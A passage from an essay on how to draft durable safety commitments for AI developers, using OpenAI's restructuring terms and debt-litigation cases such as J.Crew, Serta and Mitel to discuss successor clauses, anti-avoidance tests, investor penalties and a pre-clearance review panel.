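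OpenAI's terms already contain parts of this. Its memorandum applies the safety term to "any successor committee", so the nonprofit cannot escape it by abolishing one committee and creating another. The committee's remit covers both developing and deploying models, at the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates". That would include a subsidiary that only trains models, but perhaps not a joint venture in which OpenAI owned 49 percent. The drafters could have included every company at least 20 percent owned by OpenAI, but that would have made OpenAI responsible for companies it could not control.

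An outside interpreter protects the meaning of a term but not the consequences attached to it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, notes that Microsoft kept its rights even to models that the independent panel had verified as artificial general intelligence. A safety promise should lock in both the definition of a danger level and the safeguards that level requires.

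The test of whether the company acted mainly to avoid its duty would catch tricks that nobody had foreseen, but the drafters have to write it into the contract because courts are reluctant to add it themselves. Cleary Gottlieb's *LME Litigation in Focus* quotes the judges in the Mitel case, who observed that the lenders were "sophisticated parties" and could have prohibited the deal. Listing only forbidden moves is also risky, because a judge may conclude that the drafters meant to allow whatever they left out.

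But almost any reorganization has several purposes. A developer that puts its data centers in a separate company may want cheaper loans, lower taxes and fewer safety rules. If the panel looks only at the main purpose, the developer can prepare documents that emphasize the loans. A safer test would be whether the public has lost any protection, whatever the developer intended. The developer could still create the separate company if that company accepted the same duty before receiving any assets.

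The drafters should also forbid any contract that would penalize the developer for keeping its promise, like OpenAI's reported agreement to repay its investors. This ban might be the most expensive term of all. Investors ask for such penalties because they fear that safety rules will reduce their profits, and some will refuse to invest without them. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for its next model may be unable to turn those investors away, so it should adopt the ban before it depends on them.

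The panel would be most useful if it ruled before the developer acted. J.Crew's lenders were still arguing after the trademarks had gone, and Serta's lenders waited six years for a judgment. The developer could give the panel 30 days' notice of any merger, transfer of a model or new definition, and the panel could clear routine cases within a few days. A developer that needed to sell itself quickly to avoid bankruptcy would be harmed by even a 30-day wait, so the panel should be able to approve an urgent sale at once if the buyer signs the same promise.
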